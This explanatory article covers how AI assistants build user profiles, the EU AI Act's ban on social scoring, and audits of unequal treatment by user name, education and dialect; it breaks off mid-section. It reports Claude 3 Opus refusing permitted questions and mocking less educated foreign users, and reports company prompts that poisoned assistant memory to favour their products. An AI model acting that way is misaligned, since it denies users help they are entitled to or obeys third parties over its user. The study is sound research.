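# Implicit Ranking of Users by AI Assistants and the Risk of Social Scoring

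## How an assistant comes to know who it is talking to

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini often answer the same question differently for different people. Some of that variation is random, and some arises because the assistant has a name, a stored note or an account record that suggests who is asking. The second kind is called differential treatment. Much of it is welcome. For example, a child who asks why the sky is blue needs a simpler explanation than a physics student does. Differential treatment that serves the user's own request is called tailoring.

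Other adjustments may serve the user badly. An assistant that consistently helps some kinds of people better than others produces an implicit ranking of users by quality of treatment, even though nobody wrote down a ranking or a score. This can be compared with social scoring, in which an organisation evaluates people over time by their conduct or personal traits and then treats some of them worse, in ways that are unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to where the data came from. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what an assistant can find out about the user.

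### Why the context matters

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict which word or word fragment comes next. An assistant is a model of this kind with further training in answering requests. To write a reply, the model takes in some text, computes a probability for every possible next fragment, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats. The text it takes in is its context. If c is the context and the answer consists of fragments y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, then

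P(answer given c) = P(y₁ given c) × P(y₂ given c, y₁) × P(y₃ given c, y₁, y₂) × …

An assistant generates each word of its answer based on the context, so one extra line, such as "User is a nurse", can affect every word, even when the line is irrelevant to the question.

Users see only part of the context, which usually includes the conversation, instructions from the company and, where memory is on, notes about the user. The model does not change from one chat to the next, so an assistant that seems to remember someone depends on other software. That software stores information about the person, called the user profile, and adds it to the context of later conversations.

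In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes giving ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asking it to add a pelican costume. ChatGPT added the costume, but also a large sign he had not asked for, reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being in the town before. He also had to repeat an experiment on whether a model could work out where a photo was taken, because the model already had the location from his old chats.

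### Three types of user signal

A user signal is anything in a message, memory or account that lets an assistant infer who the user is. Sorting signals by where they appear is useful because users can see and control some of these places much better than others.

Message signals come from the request itself. Some are statements of identity, such as "I'm a retired teacher". Others are incidental details, such as a signature on a pasted letter, an employer's name in an email address, or the spelling "colour". Writing style is the least deliberate signal. Vocabulary, grammar, dialect and typing errors all correlate with age, education, region and first language. A feature that stands in for another through such a correlation is called a proxy, as a postcode can be for income. A model can pick up on proxies because the same correlations appear in its training text. It can make an inference without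 writing it down, so some researchers look for the inference inside the network. The model receives message signals even when the user is new and every memory feature is off.

Memory signals come from earlier activity and include saved memories, summaries of past chats, and email or files from accounts the user has connected. Users can also move a profile from one company's assistant to another's. Google's *Make the switch* describes a feature that gives the user a prompt to paste into a rival assistant, which then writes a summary for the user to paste into Gemini. Some entries come from third parties. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that Microsoft security researchers found more than fifty prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts instructed the assistant to remember the company as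 a trusted source or to recommend its products first.

Account signals are records the company holds because the person uses its service, such as the subscription plan, account age, device, approximate location and login frequency. They also include the output of classifiers, which are separate programs that sort messages or users into categories, for example by topic or likely age. A classifier's output may be added to the context as a line of text that the model reads. The company may also use it to block a request or send it to a different model without adding anything to the context, in which case someone who read the whole context would find no sign of the classifier.

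### The ChatGPT profile of May 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory so that new chats could draw on all of a user's past ones, at first for paying customers only. OpenAI gave users no page showing what the new feature had gathered. The security researcher Johann Rehberger asked ChatGPT to print its context and published the results in *How ChatGPT Remembers You* on his blog, Embrace The Red. He concluded that ChatGPT was working from a profile that OpenAI's software inserted into the context, rather than searching old conversations. On his accounts, the profile held assumed preferences, highlights of past topics, facts about him, all his messages from roughly forty recent chats (without ChatGPT's replies), and a block headed "User Interaction Metadata".

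Willison ran a similar prompt on his own account. The resulting profile listed strong technical expertise, a location in Half Moon Bay and a fondness for pelicans. The metadata block showed that he was on the paid Plus plan, had a 237-week-old account, was using an iPhone and had been active on 11 of the last 30 days. One line gave the main topics of his last 121 messages and labelled 30 of them "good interaction quality" (25%) and 9 "bad interaction quality" (7%), leaving 82 with neither label.

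A printout like this needs some caution, since models make things up. Rehberger's chatbot listed "memory-wipe events" that had never happened. But the metadata is probably genuine. The percentages in Willison's line agree with the counts, and the two men's printouts share a format and many fields. Willison's also listed him as active on two days in the last one day, which looks more like a bug in an automatic counter than an invention.

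Nothing shows what OpenAI used the quality labels for, and their wording leaves it unclear what they measured. A "bad" interaction could be one in which the user was abusive, or one in which ChatGPT gave a poor answer and the user complained. If OpenAI was counting poor answers, the label measured the quality of the product and had little to do with the customer. Rehberger's printout, from a test account with eight recent messages, had the topic line but no quality counts. He inferred from the topic tags that OpenAI ran a basic classifier over every chat, and the quality labels may have come from something similar.

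Whatever their purpose, the labels could have influenced answers because they were in the text that the model read. Neither man tested this by changing the labels and comparing the replies. The profile is good evidence that the model was given a customer's plan, the age of his account and some sort of grade for his recent exchanges when it answered him, but it is no evidence that he got better or worse help as a result.

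### What ChatGPT saved about 80 users

Two technically minded bloggers are a small sample, but Dash, Das and colleagues (2026) studied 80 people in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. The participants were recruited through the research platform Prolific, and each had at least 100 ChatGPT conversations. They used their right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, to obtain their data from OpenAI, and donated it to the researchers. ChatGPT saved memories by calling a tool named "bio", which left a trace in the data. The researchers used these traces to recover 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users; the other 15 had none.

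To see whether the user had asked for each entry, the team searched the preceding message for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "store". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request. ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted. A keyword search misses indirect requests, so the true share of requested memories may be a little higher, but ChatGPT would still have created most entries unprompted.

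GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then sorted the entries by content. It found personal data as the GDPR defines it in 28% of them, and data from the law's specially protected categories, such as health, sexual orientation and political opinion, in 7%. (The 28% counts any personal data, even a first name, though the CJR article gives it as the share of sensitive data.) More than half of the 65 users had at least one entry in a protected category, although OpenAI had said that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless asked. About six in ten users had an entry related to their economic situation. These shares are rough, because GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on the legal categories. Agreement was higher, at 93%, on whether an entry described a state of mind. GPT-4o found that 52% of entries did, and most of those recorded what the person wanted.

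The paper's headline figure, 84% "directly grounded", is the average share of an entry's words that also occur in the user's conversation or in memories saved earlier, so it doesn't show whether the entries are true. The overlap is 47% when entries are compared only with the message that triggered them, and it rises as more text is added to the comparison, as one would expect by chance alone. A better guide is GPT-4o's judgement of whether each entry followed from what the user had written. It rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as reasonable inferences and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Some of the low ratings are unfair because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. Others look right, such as the rating of an entry saying that a user likes Nirvana, which ChatGPT saved after the user asked for bands like Nirvana.

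That mistake is harmless. Jumping to a similar conclusion from a question about debt or a criminal charge would be more harmful, because a saved memory can affect later conversations in which the user never raises the subject. Dash and colleagues did not test for such effects. Their participants were mostly from Europe and the United States, and nearly three quarters were men. The study covers only saved memories, not the kind of metadata Willison found.

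### What users can see in late 2026

All three companies now show users much more than OpenAI did in May 2025. *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's current memory went first to paying users in the United States, in June 2026, with free users due to follow within weeks. It builds on a process OpenAI calls "dreaming", which synthesises memories from past chats and keeps them up to date. As of October 2026, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists possible sources including past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Users with the new version can open a memory summary, correct it, ask ChatGPT not to mention something again, or delete what it shows. A list of sources may also appear under a personalised answer.

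OpenAI acknowledges that the summary can leave out details that are less relevant or "unsuitable for the summary", and that the list of sources may not show every factor behind a response. Asking ChatGPT not to mention a fact does not delete the chat or email it came from. Turning off memory does not stop "limited safety and security uses of context" in rare, high-risk situations. OpenAI does not mention interaction-quality labels, but a user could not tell from the summary whether such labels still exist.

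Claude's memory became available to both free and paid users in March 2026, according to a Syracuse University notice to staff and students. At that point Claude kept a running summary of past chats. Anthropic has since replaced the summary for most users. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes short files, one per topic, that Claude writes during the conversation and that the user can read, edit or delete individually. Memory is on by default for individual accounts. Claude leaves out health, race, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists some things that Claude never saves even on request, including criminal history and immigration status. If these limits work as described, they keep several of the most obvious grounds for ranking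 people out of the stored profile, but Claude still sees the same facts when they appear in a message. Deleting a conversation does not delete the memories Claude took from it.

Gemini has the widest potential reach, because Google already holds so much of many people's correspondence and browsing. In January 2026, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced a feature that connects Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search to the assistant. Users choose which apps to link, but Google turns on the use of past chats by default. To remove a fact that came from a linked app, a user must both delete the chats that contain it and disconnect the app, because Google warns that Gemini may otherwise find it again.

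In November Google added a page that sorts what Gemini has stored about a user into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Users can edit or delete this information and see a history of changes. The page is officially available only to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working in a browser on a free account abroad.

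Most of this is the companies' own account of their products, and practice can differ. CJR reports that some supposedly deleted chatbot memories came back when Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology tested deletion in July 2025. Her test predates the current designs, so its results may no longer apply. The new pages display memory signals, but even a user who corrects every entry still has a name, a payment history and an accent in writing that can act as signals, and better software would not change that.

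### How auditors measure a difference

A user profile shows what information about the user was available to a model. To find out how that information affected the answers, researchers run a counterfactual audit, in which they send the same request with only the user signal changed and compare the answers. For example, an auditor asks what salary to request for a particular nursing job, signs one copy of the message "Thomas" and the other "Maria", and compares the figures. Because a model's answers to the same request can vary randomly, a single pair is weak evidence. The auditor has to repeat the comparison many times and check whether the answers differ more between names than between repeated requests with the same name.

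Effect size, written d, expresses how large that gap is:

d = (average for one group − average for the other) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores of individual answers spread around their average. If answers to Thomas average 82 points on a quality scale, answers to Maria average 80, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.2, which is small by the usual rule of thumb. With bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen answer to Thomas would score higher than a randomly chosen answer to Maria about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Researchers report d alongside statistical significance because an audit with enough repetitions can detect a gap too small for any user to notice.

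Classifiers need a different measure, the false positive rate, because they put people into categories and can choose the wrong one. A false positive is a person wrongly flagged as belonging to a restricted category, such as a 30-year-old whom an age-prediction system classifies as under 18. Even a low rate affects many people on services of this size. A system that misjudged 1% of adults would restrict 10,000 in every million.

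## What social scoring means

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, bans social scoring in Article 5(1)(c). Banks, insurers and tax offices score people routinely, and much of this scoring remains legal. The ban applies only when a practice meets all of these conditions:

1. An organisation supplies or uses an AI system that evaluates or classifies people.
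2. The evaluation covers a period of time and draws on people's social behaviour, or on personal characteristics that are known, inferred or predicted.
3. The resulting "social score" leads to unfavourable treatment of a person or group.
4. The treatment takes place in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the person's behaviour.

In the first draft of the law, the ban covered only public authorities. Legislators later extended it to private organisations, so it can apply to how a company treats its customers.

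### The conditions in detail

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets each condition in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Under the guidelines, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. Evaluation involves some judgement about a person, while classification can be as simple as sorting people by age or height. The quality labels in Simon Willison's ChatGPT profile might therefore have the right form for a social score, though the other conditions would still have to be met. An average of passengers' ratings for a driver is not a social score, because adding up human opinions doesn't require AI, but it could become part of one if an AI system combined it with other data.

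The time condition excludes a one-off rating based on a single, specific setting. A system that does meet the condition, in the Commission's example, uses data gathered over time by cameras and motion sensors in a refugee camp to estimate which migrants may try to abscond.

Social behaviour includes paying debts, obeying traffic rules, volunteering and using a service. Personal characteristics include income, address, health and preferences. The legal scholar Nathan Genicot concludes in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* (2025) that almost any AI-based score of an individual fits this part of the definition, including an ordinary credit score. If he is right, the first two conditions rule out very little, and whether a score is legal depends mainly on how someone uses it.

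The third condition requires a causal link between the score and the treatment. According to the European Commission, the score need not be the only cause, so the ban can apply even where a human makes the final decision, provided the AI's output plays a sufficiently important role. Treatment can be unfavourable without causing measurable harm, as when a score leads officials to single someone out for a fraud inspection. Rewards can count too, because preferring some people means treating the rest less well.

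The Commission gives an example of each of the two ways to meet the fourth condition. In the first, a tax authority selects returns for inspection partly by taxpayers' social habits and internet connections, which have no apparent bearing on tax. In the second, a municipality lowers residents' trustworthiness scores for late library books and too little volunteering, and withdraws benefits from those with low scores.

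Genicot points out that the second route does not fit most modern scoring well. The legal test compares the treatment with the person's behaviour and its "gravity", which treats every score as a punishment. But a lender that marks down an applicant because her phone contacts include people who defaulted is making a prediction, not punishing her. The lender would probably reply that the variable improves the model and is only one of many. Genicot doubts that this justifies refusing her credit, and the law does not specify how good a predictor must be.

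### Examples on both sides of the line

The European Commission gives examples of legal and prohibited scoring, and several of them concern similar activities.

| Activity | Outside the ban | Inside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | A lender assesses income, expenses and debts, and follows consumer protection law | A credit agency decides on a housing loan using unrelated personal characteristics |
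| Fraud detection | A company checks customers' transactions with its own service and responds in proportion | A welfare agency predicts benefit fraud from a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social platforms |
| Insurance | A car insurer raises a premium in proportion to dangerous driving recorded by a device in the car | A life insurer refuses or overcharges people on the basis of unrelated spending data from a bank |
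| Policing conduct | An online platform profiles users for safety, with relevant data and proportionate consequences | A municipality withdraws benefits over minor misbehaviour |

The Commission also allows an online shop to offer faster refunds to customers who buy a lot and return little, as long as everyone else keeps the standard returns process.

Some of the prohibited examples closely follow real cases. In one, a tax authority sorts child benefit claimants by suspected fraud, using criteria such as low income and dual nationality, then stops payments and demands money back, driving many families into severe hardship. The Commission compares this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In another, a labour agency scores unemployed people partly on marital status and chronic illness. This resembles a Polish system that the authorities abandoned after it was found unconstitutional.

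These examples give limited guidance. Credit scoring is outside the ban if the data are relevant and the lender treats people fairly, which is roughly what the ban requires anyway. The Commission also accepts that authorities may use data on behaviour in refugee camps to decide about resettlement, although its other camp example could fall under the ban. One could reconcile the two by comparing their purpose, data and consequences, but that is the case-by-case assessment the Commission says is always necessary.

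### Legal force and enforcement

The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The guidelines remain in use, however. In December 2026, when a ban on apps that generate fake nude images took effect, the Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* described draft guidance that would complement the existing guidelines.

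The ban on social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025 and has been enforceable since 2 August 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems already in use, can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The European Commission expects the organisations that supply and use a system to show during such a check that their scoring is legitimate, including by disclosing what data they use and where it came from.

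According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, no authority had announced any action under the social scoring ban as of mid-2026. In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, in telemarketing and other sectors. These inspections did not necessarily concern social scoring, since the agency is responsible for five of the bans in Article 5, including those on manipulation and on emotion recognition at work (*Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*).

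Authorities can also act against scoring under laws older than the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a list on which the Dutch tax administration recorded people suspected of fraud, using information from its own systems, other public bodies and third parties. The Dutch data protection authority found the list unlawful because it had no legal basis and no sufficiently defined purpose.

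### Scores that other organisations rely on

Often one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it, so each can blame the other when somebody complains. The GDPR already bears on this problem because Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent, but they come with safeguards such as the right to contest the outcome.

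Genicot traces this rule to a French law of 1978, passed partly in reaction to a health ministry scoring system called GAMIN. The system used medical certificates and data such as the parents' occupation to identify children at risk of disability, and it was more likely to flag children from poorer families. GAMIN used traditional statistics, so worries about automated scoring of people long predate modern AI.

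The main CJEU judgment on such scores concerns SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A lender refused a woman a loan after buying her score from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about the score, it told her the figure was 85.96% and described its method in general terms, but withheld the rest as confidential. SCHUFA does not lend money, so it could argue that it had made no decision about her.

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the CJEU held that the credit score could itself be an automated decision because the lender drew strongly on it. The court relied on a German court's finding that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A score's legal status therefore depends on how lenders use it, and the same score could be merely information if a bank treats it as one factor among many.

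A later CJEU judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), adds a right to an explanation. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that organisations must give people meaningful information about the logic of such decisions, including the procedures and principles behind a score.

The European Commission applies the reasoning of SCHUFA to the social scoring ban, so a score can lead to unfavourable treatment even when one organisation produces it and another uses it. Genicot notes that landlords, employers and car insurers in countries such as the United States and Canada came to consult credit scores that agencies had designed for banks. If a European employer rejected applicants because of their credit scores, he argues, the credit score could become a prohibited social score, regardless of what its designers had intended.

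The two rules overlap only partly. Article 22 covers automated decisions, even those made without AI, and it requires neither an unrelated context nor disproportionate treatment. The social scoring ban requires AI, but it has no exceptions for consent or contract, and it can cover decisions in which a human plays a real part. Covering those decisions could matter because people may defer to a score even when they are free to ignore it. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that respondents to a consultation by the Dutch data protection authority cited research in which participants relied too heavily on social scores, and that transparency did not guarantee fairer outcomes.

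### Chinese social credit

European politicians presented the ban partly as a rejection of Chinese practice. In June 2023 Thierry Breton, then the EU's internal market commissioner, said that China used social scoring "to control individuals". In the popular picture, every Chinese citizen has a single national score that rises with good deeds, falls with bad ones and determines what the person may do.

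No such national score exists. China announced a national Social Credit System in 2014, but Genicot, citing several studies, writes that it remains far from fully implemented. In practice, the name covers a mix of financial credit records, business compliance records, official blacklists and local schemes. The best-known blacklist lists people who have failed to obey a court judgment, usually an order to pay a debt. Being on it can prevent them from buying plane or high-speed train tickets.

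Some local schemes come closer to the popular picture. Genicot, drawing on the researcher Séverine Arsène, describes a project proposed by the city of Changsha. Residents would gain points for giving blood, donating to the Chinese Red Cross or volunteering with the Communist Youth League, and lose them for traffic violations, criminal convictions or failing to pay their employees. Some European driving licences also use points to track conduct, but they penalise only traffic offences, whereas the Changsha project would also reward voluntary good deeds.

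The EU ban on social scoring covers only AI systems, so it might not apply to parts of China's social credit system, even though politicians pointed to China to justify the ban. For example, a blacklist that keeps debtors off planes looks like unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, one of the harms the ban targets, but a court can maintain one with an ordinary database.

UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021 that also opposes social scoring. The campaign group CAIDP Europe cited UNESCO's position when it urged the Dutch regulator to keep the EU ban free of loopholes. Texas passed a ban in 2025 with wording similar to the EU's, but it applies only to government bodies.

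### How social scoring differs from similar practices

Tailoring an answer by simplifying it for a child does not leave the child worse off, so it is not unfavourable treatment. Giving the same simplified answer to an adult who wanted the full one would not be tailoring, but it would be social scoring only if it also met the other conditions.

Discrimination means treating people worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. It can happen in a single moment, without any record or score of people's conduct, as when a landlord turns down an applicant because of her surname. A social score that penalizes people for returning library books late can be unfair without being discriminatory in the legal sense, because those people are not a protected group.

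Price discrimination means charging different customers different prices for the same product, as a cinema does with student tickets. It doesn't require judging anyone's conduct, and the reason for the price is usually obvious. It is different when a seller builds a profile of someone over time and uses it to overcharge them. The European Commission says that targeted advertising falls outside the ban on social scoring if it meets certain conditions, and gives "exploitative and unfair differential pricing" as an example of what would violate them.

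Content moderation enforces a service's rules on what people do there. For example, a platform may suspend an account for sending threats. The data and the penalty belong to the same context, so the main question is whether the penalty is proportionate. If the platform passed its suspension records to a bank, and an AI system used them to refuse loans, the penalty would fall outside the context the data came from.

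Risk scoring estimates the probability of a particular event, such as a borrower failing to repay. This is narrower than judging a person's general character, but the ban can still apply. As the credit examples show, a risk score can become a social score if it uses irrelevant data, leads to an excessive penalty or is reused elsewhere.

These categories can overlap. A welfare agency that predicts fraud from the nationality of a claimant's spouse is doing risk scoring, may be discriminating, and, according to the Commission, is also breaking the ban on social scoring.

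### A narrow safeguard or a flexible tool

On a narrow reading, the ban is meant to stop an authoritarian government from rating its citizens' whole lives, and changes little about scoring that Europeans already do. The strongest textual support is *Recital 31* in the AI Act's explanatory introduction, which exempts "lawful evaluation practices" carried out for a specific purpose. The Act also classes credit scoring, some insurance pricing and several other kinds of scoring as high-risk, so they are allowed subject to requirements such as human oversight and data quality. It would be odd to regulate these practices in such detail and also ban them. Of the ten examples that the guidelines present as prohibited, eight involve public bodies, which also supports the narrow reading.

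Genicot defends the broader reading, on which the ban is a flexible tool for challenging ordinary scores. He relies on the wording of the article, which refers to the context and proportionality of the treatment and does not mention an authoritarian purpose. A score with a specific purpose can still lead to disproportionate treatment. On this view, a person refused a loan because of the time of day she applied, or her activity on social networks, could at least argue that the lender had broken the ban.

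The disagreement depends largely on what "lawful" means in Recital 31. The exemption is wide if a lender only has to comply with credit law, but it adds almost nothing if the lender's practice must also satisfy the social scoring ban itself. The European Commission leans towards the second reading. It says that lawful scoring for a specific purpose is allowed as long as any unfavourable treatment is justified and proportionate, and that a high-risk system can still fall under the ban in particular cases.

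This agreement between Genicot and the Commission is weaker evidence than it looks because, as he discloses, he shared a draft in August 2024 with the team writing the guidelines, which directly reproduce some of his statements. Still, the broader reading fits the wording of the article better, and a recital cannot override the article it explains. The narrow reading better describes enforcement so far, but authorities gained their powers only in August 2025, so the lack of announced cases is little evidence of how a court would decide one.

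## What audits find when the same request comes from different people

Most counterfactual audits of AI assistants test a single exchange, in which a name, a short biography or an earlier conversation signals who the user is. The gaps they report range from nothing measurable to 26 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the signal, the model and the task.

### User names in ChatGPT

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), the largest audit, is OpenAI's own study of whether ChatGPT's answers depend on the user's first name. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15% of chats, sometimes because its memory had saved a line such as "User's name is Ashley". The team collected 1.1 million opening messages that paying customers had written in English, sorted most of them into 66 common tasks, and generated answers as if the messages came from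 people with different names. The team tested six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview.

GPT-4o compared the answers because the chats were private and there were too many answers for people to compare. It rated them on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. On randomly chosen chats, its ratings showed no statistically significant difference in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers by gender or race.

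Two answers can be equally good and still reflect a stereotype, as when an assistant advises Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. To look for such stereotypes, the researchers showed GPT-4o a request and two answers without revealing who had received which. They asked whether a harmful stereotype would result from giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, from the reverse, or from neither. In earlier trials that revealed who had received each answer, GPT-4o called nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when the researchers swapped the labels.

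Some pairs will match a stereotype by luck, so the team subtracted the pairs that go the other way:

net rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

One user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picked each meaning half the time regardless of the name, a quarter of response pairs would give Ashley education projects and Anthony engineering projects, a quarter would do the opposite, and the net rate would be zero. The actual mix of projects differed between Ashley and Anthony. But the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some", so an effect found with one wording may not appear with a slightly different one.

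Across random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% of pairs for every model. Rates were highest in open-ended writing. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when writing stories, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. Eloundou and colleagues also tested models before and after reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found that biases were roughly 3 to 12 times smaller afterward.

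These numbers are reassuring, but OpenAI was auditing its own product with data that outsiders cannot obtain. The result for gender is more reliable, because GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with those of human raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White users and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White users. Models from Anthropic and Meta did not agree with human raters substantially better, so the weaker agreement was probably not due to GPT-4o favoring models from its own family. A first name also reveals little about schooling or fluency, and audits of those traits have found much larger gaps.

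### Education, English proficiency and country of origin

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) placed a short first-person biography before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, varying the user's education, English proficiency and country. They took 1,000 questions from SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and 817 from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Meta's Llama 3, and ran each test four times.

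In one experiment, the researchers wrote pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language, so that only education differed. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and test | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
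| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, misconceptions | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3, misconceptions | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

The three models behaved quite differently. Claude did somewhat worse for the less educated American and far worse for the less educated Iranian, for whom its science score was 26 points lower than with no biography. GPT-4 showed no significant change. Llama lost accuracy on science with every biography and did worse for the educated American than for the less educated one, but its scores on misconceptions went up. That looks more like a small model confused by irrelevant text than one that gives worse answers to people of lower status.

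Another experiment used real doctoral students' biographies, with identifying details changed, and less educated counterparts written with GPT-4's help. Claude's accuracy did not fall for every foreign user. On questions about misconceptions, it scored 82.2% for an educated Chinese man, higher than with no biography, but 72.3% for an educated Iranian woman. With the less educated biographies, all three models were less accurate on science questions. GPT-4's accuracy fell by two to three points regardless of the user's country, while Claude's fell by three to four points for Americans and 11 to 16 for Iranians and Chinese.

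Part of Claude's loss in accuracy came from refusals, which count as incorrect answers. Averaged over both tests, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a biography. It refused only 3.0% of questions from less educated Americans, so low education alone did not cause the increase. GPT-4 refused almost no questions. Llama refused less educated foreign users slightly more often than it refused other groups (1.8%, against 0.6% to 1.6%), but about as often as with no biography.

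After reading the refusals, the researchers judged 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Some imitated broken English. In other, polite refusals, Claude declined to "guess and possibly mislead" a less educated user but answered the same question correctly for someone else. It also withheld answers about nuclear power, anatomy and the 9/11 attacks from less educated Iranian or Russian users.

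Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training on human ratings may teach models to withhold information from people they might mislead. OpenAI found in a before-and-after comparison that such training reduced gender stereotypes, but it could still introduce a different bias.

The MIT News article *Study* overstates the results by reporting significant drops for all three models on both tests. GPT-4's drop on science questions was not significant in the main comparison. All three models date from the first half of 2024, although the paper was presented in January 2026. The results are good evidence that a widely used assistant once treated some users much worse, but they do not show how its successors behave.

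### Dialect and writing style

A user's writing style can affect how a model responds even when the user gives no personal details. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether models continue a text in the dialect in which it began. All six models favoured continuations in standard American English, even after text in African American English. Grammatical features triggered this preference most strongly. Someone who wants help finishing a message in African American English would therefore tend to get a continuation in standard American English, which fails to follow the user's lead even if the information is accurate.

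Dialect can also affect accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) compared multiple-choice questions in standard American English with versions in six other varieties, including Appalachian, Indian and Singaporean English. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), a review of such research, reports bias against all six. It also describes an evaluation in which native speakers of ten English varieties found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often used demeaning or stereotypical language when replying to non-standard varieties.

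Dialect does not change every kind of answer. Earlier researchers found no significant difference in the places to live and universities that models recommended to writers of African American English and standard English. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) cites that result but argues that comparing two well-studied dialects misses most of the variation in how people write.

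Their own audit used 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, from a dataset that records each person's gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. They placed each conversation before a new question, as if the same user had asked it next. The questions concerned medical symptoms, legal rights, US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Nearly all had yes-or-no answers that should not depend on who was asking; the salary questions required a dollar figure. They tested Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

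In some subject areas, the models' answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and White users, or between women and men. Chance alone would produce such a difference on about 5% of questions. But the researchers chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer. The share would probably be lower for ordinary questions.

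The average gaps were small. Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications, but the largest gap was just over $400. For the yes-or-no questions, the average effects of gender and ethnicity were a few percentage points at most, even where a model was evenly split between yes and no. Some of the gaps are still worrying. Both models were less likely to tell women that they qualified for benefits, although eligibility did not depend on gender, and less likely to tell older people to see a doctor than younger people with the same symptoms.

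Kearney and colleagues describe these as effects of the way people talk, but the conversations also differed in content. Some participants had discussed their values or a controversial subject, and some may have said who they were. The audit therefore measures the combined effect of everything a conversation reveals about its author. It also provides little evidence about African American English in particular, because most of the Black participants came from Africa.

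### Non-native English

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tried to separate the parts of writing that make up fluency. They took real requests that people had written to chatbots in Chinese, mostly for help with writing, and had a language model translate each into English at different levels of skill, from 1 to 4 on five dimensions: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (spelling and punctuation). The resulting dataset, FABLE, has 190,911 English requests. Zhou and colleagues gave a sample of 5,000 requests to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

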